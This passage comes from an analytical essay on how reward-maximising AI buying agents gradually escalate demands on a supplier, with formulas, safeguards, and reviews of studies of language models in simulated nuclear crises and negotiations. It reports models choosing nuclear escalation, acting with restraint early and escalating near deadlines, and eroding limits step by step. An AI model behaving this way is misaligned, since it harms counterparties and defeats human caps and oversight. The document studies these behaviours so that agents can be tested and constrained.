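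A more patient agent does demand less here. With γ = 0.99, the best demand falls to about 0.09, because the agent risks crossing the threshold every month, not only in the first. A loss from crossing also has a much stronger effect than it did with a fixed threshold. At a demand of x, the agent gains x with probability 1 − x each month and loses C with probability x, so its average monthly gain is x(1 − x − C). No positive demand is worth making if C is 1 or more, whereas with a fixed threshold C had to reach 10.

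Many suppliers will be somewhere in between, with a limit that varies slightly around a stable level. Johari and Schmit proved that a constant demand then earns nearly as much as the best policy. If θ never strays more than 0.01 from its usual level, a constant demand of 0.49 earns at most 0.2 less than the best policy, out of a total of about 2.5. But Gieczewski shows that even small fluctuations can give the agent a reason to escalate slowly instead.

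### When a crossing may bring only a warning

Gradual learning becomes useful if the supplier sometimes complains about an excessive demand instead of leaving. Let p be the chance that the supplier stays after such a demand, as in Johari and Schmit's softer model. Let l be the highest demand it has accepted and u the lowest it has objected to.

The best policy resembles bisection, the method of finding a number by repeatedly testing a point inside the remaining range. When the supplier accepts a demand, the agent tries a higher one. When the supplier complains, the agent tries a demand between the last accepted one and the one that caused the complaint. But the agent stops searching before it finds θ and repeats the last accepted demand from then on. Johari and Schmit call this partial learning.

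In the supplier example, we can work out when the agent should stop. Suppose it considers raising its demand from l by a tiny amount e. If the supplier tolerates this, the agent gains e every month. The chance of a crossing is e / (u − l). A crossing costs the agent this month's reward and, with probability 1 − p, all future rewards too. Spread over all future months, that is a loss of (1 − pγ)l per month. The increase is therefore worth trying only if

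u − l > (1 − pγ) l.

With p = 0 and no upper bound below 1, the agent stops once the supplier has accepted 0.5, as it should. The table gives the stopping points for a supplier that has accepted 0.4, with γ = 0.9.

| Chance that the supplier stays after a crossing | The agent stops searching when u is at most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.476 |
| 100% | 0.44 |

In the last row, the agent eventually stops searching, even though the supplier never leaves and the agent could find θ as precisely as it liked. Each failed attempt loses a month's discount, and at some point the possible improvement is too small to justify that loss.

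The agent learns least about the most tolerant suppliers. If p = 0.5 and the supplier has never objected, the agent stops raising its demands once the supplier has accepted about 0.65. Similarly, in Johari and Schmit's numerical solution for a user with a threshold of 0.9, the policy raises its demands at first but never comes close to 0.9. The buyer could gain more from the most tolerant suppliers, but only by taking the same risk with every supplier that had accepted 0.65, and many of them have limits just above that.

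The agent's best first demand depends on how likely the supplier is to leave after a crossing. Johari and Schmit found that it is above 0.5 if the supplier will almost certainly stay. An early refusal then does little harm, and an acceptance shows at once that the supplier is tolerant. If the supplier will probably leave and the agent is patient enough, the best first demand is below 0.5. Starting lower gives the agent an accepted demand to return to if a later one brings a warning. The agent can never use this fallback if every crossing ends the relationship.

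*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) proves a related result for recommendation systems that are given the preferences of each type of user but not the current user's type. In a broad class of these problems, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations.

The agent can also choose when to experiment. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) studies an app whose users are more likely to end their visit after a bad experience. Its algorithm tries unfamiliar items when the user liked the last one and sticks to well-tested items when the user didn't. Suppose a user leaves only after disliking two items in a row, and the best item pleases the user 90% of the time and another item 80%. Showing the weaker item once reduces the expected number of future likes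 by 1 if the user liked the previous item, but by 10 if the user disliked it.

In their model, users come back later, so the app gets many chances to learn. A supplier that leaves for good ends those chances, but the lesson about timing probably still applies if complaints wear down the supplier's patience. After a warning, the agent should return to a demand the supplier has accepted and wait for relations to recover before trying anything new.

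### Learning from the customers who leave

An agent with many counterparties doesn't need to know F beforehand. Johari and Schmit suggest an algorithm that divides the possible demands into a limited number of levels, chooses one for each new customer and keeps it until that customer leaves. It favours the levels that have earned the most so far, but adds a bonus to those it has rarely tried, so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a good level.

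The algorithm's shortfall is how much less reward it earns than an algorithm that knows F and the reward for each demand from the start. With n customers, the total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of n log n, provided that the reward has a single well-shaped peak. Going from 2,000 to 200,000 customers raises this bound about 13-fold, so the bound on the shortfall per customer falls by a factor of about 8. No algorithm that makes one constant demand of each customer can do much better in the worst case. Whether an algorithm could learn faster by varying its demands on the same customer is an open question.

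In Johari and Schmit's simulation of 2,000 users, the most successful strategy lost the first 110 while learning their thresholds. If it then asked the remaining 1,890 for 0.5, the best demand, it would lose about 945 of them. Even an agent that knew F perfectly would lose about 1,000. Most departures therefore result from the objective, and faster learning can't prevent them. A publisher that wants to keep more readers has to add a loss for each departure, as in the supplier example, or cap the share it is willing to lose.

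Researchers running phase I cancer trials face an analogous problem. They look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate, and they can learn about high doses only by giving them to somebody. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained a program on simulated trials with 4 to 10 dose levels. After each group of three patients, the program raised the dose, lowered it or left it unchanged. It earned 1 point for selecting the right dose at the end of the trial, or for correctly concluding that no dose was safe, and lost 1 point otherwise. In one version, it also lost 0.05 points for each toxic reaction severe enough to count against the dose.

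The table gives averages over 5,000 simulated test trials. The ranges cover two training settings for the trained programs and four standard designs for the conventional methods.

| Method | Right conclusion | Severe reactions per trial | Patients given unsafe doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the penalty | 56.1–56.8% | 6.5–7.0 | 17.7–19.1% |
| Trained without the penalty | 59.5–60.5% | 9.1–9.8 | 31.6–35.8% |
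| Conventional designs | 58.8–59.6% | 8.2–8.4 | 27.1–29.3% |

Without the penalty, the program learned slightly more but exposed far more patients to unsafe doses. Each additional correct conclusion came with roughly 56 to 96 additional severe reactions, depending on the training setting. The conventional designs were about as accurate as the program without the penalty and did less harm. They include rules for abandoning toxic doses, which the program lacked.

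A penalty of 0.05 also looks stricter or milder depending on what we compare it with. A right conclusion scores 2 points more than a wrong one, so getting one more conclusion right offsets the penalty for up to 40 severe reactions. Yuan recommends setting the penalty by an explicit standard of safety or usefulness instead of picking the value that gives the highest total reward. The same applies to C. A designer can calculate the share of suppliers the agent will lose at each value of C and show the figures to the people who would have to replace them.

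The analogy is limited because a patient's body doesn't bargain or resent a high dose, as a supplier might. The trial can also use one patient's reaction to protect the next, whereas a manufacturer with one supplier has no other supplier with whom to apply what it learns.

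## Preventing slow escalation when the limit fluctuates or moves

If the supplier's limit is fixed, an agent that knows F gains nothing by raising its demand a little each month. But real suppliers have good and bad months, and Gieczewski shows that even slight variation can reverse this result. If the supplier judges each month's demand on its own and the agent can't tell in advance how good the month will be, the agent earns the most by continuing to raise its demand until the supplier leaves, which happens eventually with probability 1. Gieczewski labelled the 2023 draft preliminary and incomplete and still listed it as a working paper in 2026, but the core of the argument is short enough to check by hand.

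### Why a small step looks almost free

Suppose the supplier's usual limit θ never changes, but its limit in any one month can be up to η = 0.1 higher or lower, with every value in that range equally likely. The agent has learned from long experience that the usual limit is at least 0.6. The supplier would therefore accept a demand of 0.5 even in the worst month.

Now the agent asks for slightly more, 0.5 + ν. The supplier leaves only if two unlikely things coincide: its usual limit lies within ν of 0.6, and the month is within ν of the worst possible. If f is the density of the agent's beliefs just above 0.6, the first has probability fν. The second has probability ν/(2η). Even when both are true, the supplier leaves only half the time, because the two shortfalls together have to be large enough. The chance of a crossing is

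fν × ν/(2η) × ½ = fν² / (4η).

With f = 1 and ν = 0.01, this is 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. At γ = 0.9, a supplier that gives 0.5 a month is worth 5, so the expected loss is 0.00125. The gain is 0.01, eight times the expected loss. If the usual limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, f is 2.5 and the expected loss is still only about 0.003.

When the threshold varies monthly, the risk grows with the square of the step. Halving a step then halves the gain but cuts the risk to a quarter, whereas with a fixed threshold it halves both, and a smaller step is no better a bet than a larger one. So under monthly variation, some step is small enough to be worth taking, however much the agent stands to lose. For example, if losing the supplier also carries a one-off penalty of 50, a step of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.00025 × 55, or about 0.014, and is no longer worth taking. A step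 of 0.005 has an expected loss of about 0.003 and is worth taking. A penalty for crossing the threshold therefore slows the escalation but doesn't stop it.

### How the steps add up

At a demand of 0.51, a supplier with a usual limit of 0.605 has a 2.5% chance each month of finding the demand excessive. It will probably stay for a year or two, but its limit will eventually drop below 0.51. So will the limit of every other supplier whose usual limit is between 0.60 and 0.61. If the agent keeps its demand at 0.51, the eventual chance of losing the supplier is therefore fν, or 1%, which is 40 times the risk in the first month.

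If the supplier is still there after many years, its usual limit is probably at least 0.61. Asking for 0.51 is now about as safe as asking for 0.50 was, so the next step looks as attractive as the last. In his proof, Gieczewski supposes that the agent's demands settle at a level that some suppliers tolerate for good. After a long enough wait, nearly every supplier that could leave at that level has left. A slightly higher demand then carries almost no risk, so settling there can't have been the best policy.

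Schelling illustrated salami tactics with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, until his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight. Gieczewski's examples include China's island-building in the South China Sea and an employer who keeps adding work for the same pay.

The process can be very slow. For a case in which the agent finds out after each month how bad the month was, Gieczewski derives an approximate monthly chance of losing a short-sighted supplier:

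ηf × ((1 − γ) / (fθ₀ − γ))²,

where θ₀ is the lowest usual limit that the agent has not ruled out. With θ₀ = 0.6, f = 2.5 and η = 0.1, the chance is about 0.7% a month at γ = 0.9 and 0.01% at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent takes smaller steps, but the supplier still leaves in the end. At 0.7% a month, a six-month trial would have about a 96% chance of ending with the supplier still there.

### Sudden jumps

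A long series of small increases can also end in a large one. Suppose that 75% of suppliers have usual limits spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the other 25% have limits between 0.8 and 1, and monthly variation is tiny. The best opening demand is about 0.3, which nearly every supplier accepts. The agent then raises its demand in small steps and gradually loses the less tolerant suppliers.

When the demand reaches about 0.45, a supplier that hasn't left has a 56% chance of belonging to the tolerant group. Demanding 0.8 is then worth 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.45 a month, the same as staying at 0.45, so the agent jumps to 0.8. After years of barely noticeable increases, it takes a 44% risk of losing the supplier in one month. Gieczewski finds that this pattern is typical when beliefs about θ have several peaks. The agent moves slowly through the levels where many limits lie and jumps across the gaps between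 them. A history of small increases therefore doesn't show that the next one will be small.

All this assumes that the agent's beliefs are spread smoothly. Suppose a precedent creates a 40% chance that the usual limit is exactly 0.3, and the agent has ruled out anything lower. If η = 0.1, the agent is safe at 0.20. Moving to 0.21 has a 2% chance of ending the relationship, because a supplier whose usual limit is exactly 0.3 would end it in 5% of months. That supplier is worth 2, so the agent would take an expected loss of 0.04 to gain 0.01. A clear precedent can hold back an agent that would otherwise keep escalating.

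### If the supplier looks ahead

The supplier's expectation of worse terms can restrain the agent, depending on how patient the supplier is and whether the agent can commit to a schedule of future demands, for instance in a long-term contract.

| The supplier | The agent can commit | The agent can't commit |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each month separately | Leaves eventually | Leaves eventually |
| Looks ahead, but is less patient than the agent | Leaves eventually | Depends on what the supplier can see |
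| Looks ahead and is at least as patient as the agent | May stay for good | Depends on what the supplier can see |

Suppose the contract includes an increase in year five. A patient supplier cares about it from the start, so it is a little more likely to leave in every bad month before then. This added risk accumulates over many months and deters the agent from planning the increase. An impatient supplier hardly reacts to an increase so far in the future.

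Without a contract, this deterrent disappears. By year five, any suppliers that left early because they expected an increase are gone, and keeping the demand down won't bring them back. The agent can still have a reason to hold back if the supplier sees exactly what the agent demands. Even a tiny excess may then convince the supplier that much larger ones will follow, and it may leave at once. But if the supplier sees only its total burden each month, it can't tell a slightly higher demand from bad luck. Gieczewski proves that the supplier then eventually leaves, provided the very worst months are rare enough. The result still holds if the supplier has a few milder responses that carry some risk of a break.

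A supplier's patience can even lead the agent to demand more. In one example that Gieczewski solves exactly, the agent can't commit and learns after each month what kind of month it was. A more patient supplier tolerates more because, if it stays, it can still leave later. The agent raises its demand to match, so the chance of a break each month stays the same.

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) also finds that the outcome depends on what each side can see. In its model, one party claims a share of something and the other sees only a noisy signal of how much, as when a regulator measures a factory's pollution. The two sides know each other's preferences. If both can see the signal and it is informative enough, a tripwire can work, where the responder refuses when the reading is above a set level, and this may lead to permanent conflict. The responder has a reason to enforce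 the rule because letting such a reading pass would also end the cooperation.

This kind of deterrence fails if only the responder sees the signal, at least when both sides base their strategies on their shared history. If a refusal can't be undone, the probability of conflict approaches 1 over time, regardless of who sees the signal. Wolitzky suggests that firms and governments could deter cyberattacks better by disclosing attacks. The buyer could similarly send the supplier a monthly statement of everything the agent has obtained, so that both sides work from the same figures.

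### What a fixed cap costs

An agent whose demand can't rise can't ratchet, and Johari and Schmit have a result that limits how much reward it gives up. Suppose the supplier's limit never strays more than y from its usual level, and each extra unit of demand adds at most L to the reward. Some constant demand then earns at most

2yL / (1 − γ)

less than the best possible policy. With y = 0.01, L = 1 and γ = 0.9, this gives the earlier figure of 0.2.

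The proof compares the case where every month is as bad as possible with the case where every month is as good as possible. In the worst case, the limit is y lower, and an agent that asks for y less than usual loses at most yL a month. In the best case, even the optimal policy gains at most yL a month. Any real sequence of months lies between these cases. In the supplier example, a constant demand of 0.49 earns at least 2.45 and no policy can earn more than about 2.55, so the cap reduces earnings by at most about 0.1.

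This is consistent with Gieczewski's result, because endless escalation can be the best policy and still earn only slightly more than a constant demand. A designer who cares at all about keeping the supplier should therefore give up the extra reward. The argument is weaker when the limit fluctuates a lot. With y = 0.1, the formula allows a loss of 2, and even the direct comparison allows a loss of about 1.

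Even with a cap of 0.49, the agent loses about half of all new suppliers. Those with a usual limit below 0.48 leave in the first month, and those between 0.48 and 0.50 leave once they have a bad enough month. The cap protects only the more tolerant half, whose patience the agent would otherwise have worn down too. To protect the relationship, the designer has to set the cap using a limit on risk, as for a supplier with a fixed threshold.

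The cap also needs a margin for months when the limit drops, and real fluctuations may have no firm maximum. Suppose the supplier's monthly limit follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A constant demand of 0.4 then has a 24% chance of exceeding the limit at least once in a year, while a demand of 0.3 has a 0.04% chance.

### Limits that drift

A fixed cap can also become too high if the limit falls. If rising costs lower the supplier's limit by 0.005 a month, the limit falls by 0.18 in three years. The agent's record contains only acceptances until the limit drops to the cap.

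Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target*, studied a seller who sets a price each period for a buyer whose valuation moves by at most ε per period. The seller sees only whether the buyer buys, much as the buyer's agent sees only whether the supplier accepts. The seller's algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep an interval that is certain to contain the buyer's valuation.
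2. Charge the lowest price in the interval, which the buyer will accept.
3. Widen the interval by ε at both ends, because the valuation may have moved.
4. When the interval becomes too wide, test prices inside it until it is narrow again, then go back to step 2.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per period is √ε if an adversary controls the movement and ε^(2/3) if the movement is random. No algorithm can do better in the worst case. With ε = 0.01, the figure for the adversarial case is 0.1. Not knowing ε makes little difference, because the seller can start with a low guess and double it whenever the buyer's responses contradict it.

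The fourth step is the problem for a manufacturer with one supplier. A buyer who declines a price comes back next period, but a supplier who refuses a demand may not. Without that step, the interval only gets wider. If the supplier has accepted 0.30 and its limit can fall by 0.005 a month, the agent can be certain of only 0.295 next month and 0.24 in a year. If the supplier then accepts 0.295 next month, the agent learns nothing new. An agent that insists on certainty therefore has to keep lowering its demand, and reaches zero after five years. To avoid this, the designer has to accept some risk or find evidence that doesn't depend on testing the supplier, such as its published accounts.

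It helps to measure how much room is left before a constraint is violated, not just whether a violation occurred. The algorithm in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) does this, and at each step it subtracts the most that the constraint could have tightened since the last step. The set of permitted actions can shrink, and the algorithm stops if the set becomes empty. With high probability, every action in the set is safe. An agent that knew it had 0.08 to spare, and that the limit could fall by at most 0.01 a month, could go eight months without a new measurement.

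This guarantee requires a known maximum speed of change, at least one action that is safe at the start, and reliable measurements. The case study by Li and colleagues used gas compressors, which have sensors. With a supplier, the closest equivalent to a sensor reading is the tone and speed of its replies.

Recent work also shows how much learning costs when constraints move. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among several actions under unknown constraints. If the constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that both average regret and average violation shrink towards zero. The paper therefore measures the total change by a number C, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors in its bounds:

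| What the agent sees after each round | Total violation | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| The results of every possible action | √T + C | √T + C |
| The results of the chosen action only | √T + C | √T + C√T |

With T = 10,000 rounds and C = 50, all the bounds are 150 except the last, which is 5,100. The second row applies to a buyer's agent, because it sees only how the supplier responds to the demand it makes. These bounds don't let good months cancel out bad ones, but √T alone is about 11 for ten years of monthly dealings, and an average that improves over time doesn't help if the supplier leaves after one crossing.

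Nearly all of this work needs some bound on how much the limit can move. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026), for example, assumes that the seller knows in advance a bound on the total change. A manufacturer could estimate one from how far the supplier's terms with other customers have moved in past years, and should add a margin for events such as a change of sales director.

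### Limits that respond to the agent

Drift of this kind doesn't depend on the agent's own behaviour. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) explicitly assumes that the seller's current price doesn't control how market conditions change over time. This assumption is often false when two parties watch each other.

Sometimes the limit loosens. After the supplier has granted a discount for three years, it becomes normal, and the supplier's managers may stop asking whether they can afford it. Language models can show a similar weakness. In pilot experiments for *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), models tended to refuse an extreme request made at the outset but were more likely to give in when the pressure built gradually. Gieczewski also mentions models of crises in which each concession weakens the side that makes it, until fighting back would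 hurt it too much. If the agent has worn down a limit, the designer shouldn't treat the looser limit as permission to go further.

In other cases the limit tightens because the counterparty has noticed a pattern. Suppose the supplier's limit is 0.5 minus twice the increase in the buyer's demand over the past year. The agent's demand starts at 0.30 and rises by 0.01 a month. After six months, the demand is 0.36 and the limit has dropped to 0.38. In the seventh month, the demand is 0.37 and the limit is 0.36, so the supplier leaves. An agent that believed the limit was fixed at 0.5 would have expected to stay safe for more than another year. If the agent had stopped at 0.36 and waited a year, the limit would have returned to 0.5.

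Some evidence suggests that AI systems also react late and abruptly. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) tested eight model configurations with sequences of five increasingly abusive prompts. Across 384 conversations, the assistant never broke off outright in the first three turns. It did so four times at the fourth turn and 62 times at the fifth. The experiment can't separate the effect of the accumulated history from that of the harsher final prompt. Either way, anyone who judged the assistants' tolerance by the first three turns would have overestimated it.

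Counterparties can also learn to anticipate the agent's tactics. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses the Iran crisis to argue that repeated pressure can lead the other side to adapt to the pattern of signals instead of the demands behind them. For example, a supplier that expects a request for further concessions every January might raise its list price in December.

### Five safeguards and how they fail

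The following procedure limits escalation whether the supplier's limit fluctuates, drifts or responds:

1. Cap the total cost of the agent's demands to the supplier. Set the cap below the estimated limit by a margin that covers bad months, and enforce it outside the model.
2. Give evidence of tolerance an expiry date. Until then, reduce each accepted demand by the amount the limit could have fallen since. Keep records of punishments.
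3. Set a total risk budget for the whole relationship, and deduct from it every time the demand goes up.
4. After a warning, return to a demand that the supplier accepted well before the trouble began, and stay there for a fixed period.
5. Allow only a named person to raise the cap.

A cap that covers only discounts fails because the agent can save money in other ways. The cap should also be a fixed number, because one defined relative to recent practice can rise every year. If the agent may ask for 5% more than last year, a discount of 0.30 can grow to 0.49 in ten years.

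Expiry dates can backfire if the agent returns to its original guess when old evidence expires. Suppose an agent starts by treating every limit from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and has repeated a demand of 0.30 because of an old complaint about 0.40. If the complaint expires, the agent may again judge 0.50 to be the best demand. The expiry of evidence should therefore only lower the permitted demand. A fixed date can also be much too late, so a change of sales director should trigger an immediate review.

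How far a risk budget lets the agent escalate depends on how the designer counts risk. Suppose the budget is 5% and the agent deducts 0.025% for each step of 0.01, which is the first month's risk in the earlier example. It could take 200 steps, enough to raise its demand from nothing to twice the list price. If it instead deducts the eventual risk of 1% per step, it can take only five. The budget also must not renew every year.

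Backing off after a warning doesn't help if the supplier leaves without complaining first. Where warnings rarely lead to a break, the agent may learn to treat each one as a harmless measurement of the limit and try again as soon as the waiting period ends. To prevent this, the designer can lower the cap after every warning and keep it there until somebody approves a change. The supplier may then learn that it benefits from complaining and do it more often, which would reduce the buyer's savings but wouldn't end the relationship.

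Human approval can fail if the agent decides when to ask for it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied when language models hand a decision to a person instead of acting themselves. The implicit threshold for doing so differed by 25 percentage points between a small and a large Qwen3.5 model, and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. These differences weren't predictable from the models' size or design. Decisions became nearly optimal when the models were told the costs and used extended reasoning, and fine-tuning improved them further, but the tests covered only simple yes-or-no predictions. Ordinary software can enforce a cap without relying on the model's judgement.

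The person who approves increases can also let the limit creep up. A request to go from 0.39 to 0.40 looks trivial, especially if the last nine requests caused no trouble. The request form should show the total rise from 0.30 to 0.40 since the relationship began, the eventual risk of losing the supplier, and every complaint so far. It also helps to allow only one request a year and to send it to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings.

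## Testing whether an agent shows restraint

Before relying on an agent, even one with a cap on its demands, the designer needs to know how it behaves when it could gain by pressing harder. A useful test gives the agent that incentive and a counterparty whose limit it could work out. Most published tests of language models in conflicts include only the incentive, so they measure how willing a model is to escalate, not how well it judges the counterparty's limit.

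### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation and the opponent's credibility.
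2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intention publicly.
4. Choose an action privately, which could differ from the announcement.

The program then revealed both actions at once. The models chose from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne also gave each one a score: 0 for returning to the starting positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Any nuclear action, even a threat, carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

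| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Average error in predicting the opponent | 85 points | 149 points | 97 points |
| Average direction of the error | 6 too high | 55 too high | 43 too low |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

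Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic one. No model chose any of them, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The models also rarely backed down when threatened. They lowered their level of action in the next turn after only 27% of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of those threats and often failed to carry them out, so ignoring them was partly reasonable.

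GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The median of GPT-5.2's highest level in each game was 175 without a deadline, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward without using them, and 900 with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both settings.

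### Why opponents misjudged GPT-5.2

In one game with a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On turn 18, it threatened nuclear action but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would next try an all-out conventional war, but it chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident escalated into strategic nuclear war.

Claude made a similar mistake in turn 11 of a 12-turn game. It was about one point short of the five-point lead that would have won the game outright, and it took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. It predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won the game.

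Both opponents treated restraint as a fixed trait of GPT-5.2. But they had observed GPT-5.2 only on turns when it could still safely wait, so their records were poor evidence of what it would do when it was about to lose. Averaging the forecast errors hides this problem, because most turns were uneventful and one bad forecast near the end could decide the game. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes the reason GPT-5.2 gave in a deadline game: "The risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes."

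An agent that maximises reward has good reason to demand more as a contract nears its end. In the earlier example where the supplier's limit takes a new random value each month, the best demand is about 0.24 if the relationship has no end date. If the contract has a fixed end date, the best demands for its last three months are 0.33, 0.39 and 0.50, because the agent has fewer future discounts to lose. A designer who has only watched the agent in the middle of a contract will not see this increase.

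The rules of Payne's game also favored escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory at the other's expense. Neither side could punish the other's pressure by ending the relationship, and the game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war in the same turn. The game therefore tested how well models predict an opponent and how far they will escalate, but not whether they can stay below a limit.

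The deadline may not explain the whole jump from 175 to 900 either. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". A cleaner test would change only the deadline.

### What the 95% figure counts

Commentators often quote Payne's finding that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games, which is higher than the rate for any of the three models. The 95% is the share of games in which at least one side reached 450, or 20 out of 21. The models' rates are instead shares of the times each model took part, which was 14 if a game against itself counts twice. Their rates of 86%, 79% and 64% correspond to 12, 11 and 9 times, or 32 out of 42 in all. The figures agree if both sides reached 450 in 12 games and only one side did in another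 eight.

Both figures seem to include every action scored at 450 or more. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats rather than strikes. The figures for the highest level also include accidents. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but had chosen 725 in one case and 950 in the other. So 95% is not the chance that a particular model will deliberately use a nuclear weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released stronger models since then, so the rates may no longer apply.

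### Where the escalation comes from

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between language models show how language models behave, not how human leaders would act. This matters to a military planner but not to a designer, who wants to know about the model. Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalated because they learned from writing about nuclear strategy, which contains a lot about threats and resolve and much less about how to back down or tolerate defeat. That would fit the complete absence of concessions in Payne's games.

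League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game rather than the model. They ran their own crisis game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, in which the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side more tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

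They ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no fixed list of moves and, at first, no set goals, and they say they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model version and one scenario, varying only the goals and the format of the moves.

Even if League and Dawson are right, their result offers a manufacturer little reassurance, because its buying agent is trained to save money and so will always have a goal. A test that gives the agent no goal would not reproduce the conditions in which it will work.

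### Tests of willingness alone

Two other studies also tested GPT-5.2, and their results were almost opposite. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move in a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons, where launching guaranteed a win. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of the test. A claim that a model is restrained therefore needs a description of the test behind it.

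Neither study involves reading a counterparty's limit. Jensen and colleagues' scenarios end after a single answer, and Touchent's opponent can't retaliate. But both show how much the details of a test can change the outcome:

- Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.
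- The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they were advising North Korea, and in 10% when they were advising the United States.
- In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in one scenario and launched anyway in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37%.

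A buyer's agent that negotiates in several languages needs a test in each of them.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models respect a published limit, the legal ban on attacking civilian targets. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all broke it, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. The models didn't need to work out where the limit was, so this was a test of obedience. The average civilian harm they were willing to accept rose from 16.5 points early in a conflict to 27.7 later on, a trend that asking only once would have missed.

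*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates American pressure on Denmark over Greenland and lets players respond to each other. But it counts escalatory actions without measuring whether a player exceeded another's tolerance, so it too mainly measures willingness to escalate. Models escalated in 10.7% of actions at baseline, 28.6% when the prompt stressed possible American coercion, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. These figures need some caution because about a third of all the game files came from a stand-in program instead of a real model. Even among the 2,572 English games used for the main results, 317 came from the stand-in.

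Only one of the military exercises pitted an AI system against people whose tolerance it could misjudge. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation to account for the risk of NATO retaliation. Over five turns, ChatGPT blocked a Norwegian boarding party with armed ships, banned oil exports and carried out deniable underwater operations, but stayed below open conflict.

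Participants noticed that the AI seemed to increase the pressure step by step whatever NATO did. So although its behaviour looks like what a designer would want, the penalty may have kept it below war without making it respond much to NATO. The organisers ran the exercise once, and they were judging whether the AI behaved like Russia rather than how close it came to NATO's limit.

### Negotiations in which the other side can walk away

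Tests from commerce come closer to the supplier example. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a language model sells optional car features to simulated buyers. Each buyer has a hidden maximum price and a hidden readiness to walk away. The further an offer exceeds that maximum, the more likely the buyer is to end the negotiation. The models reached a deal in more than 99% of negotiations, so they hardly ever drove a buyer away.

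The models lost few buyers because they asked for too little. The best model made an average profit of $6,749 per buyer, barely more than the $6,572 from choosing moves at random. A simple rule that started high and made concessions earned $14,774. The models would still have scored nearly full marks on a test that counted only lost buyers.

Models can also be slow to reach agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they agreed in 99.4% of supply-chain negotiations in which the seller moved first, but took an average of 2.99 rounds, compared with 1.50 for ideal agents that updated their beliefs correctly. After accounting for the cost of delay, the models kept 65.8% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 92.9% for the ideal agents.

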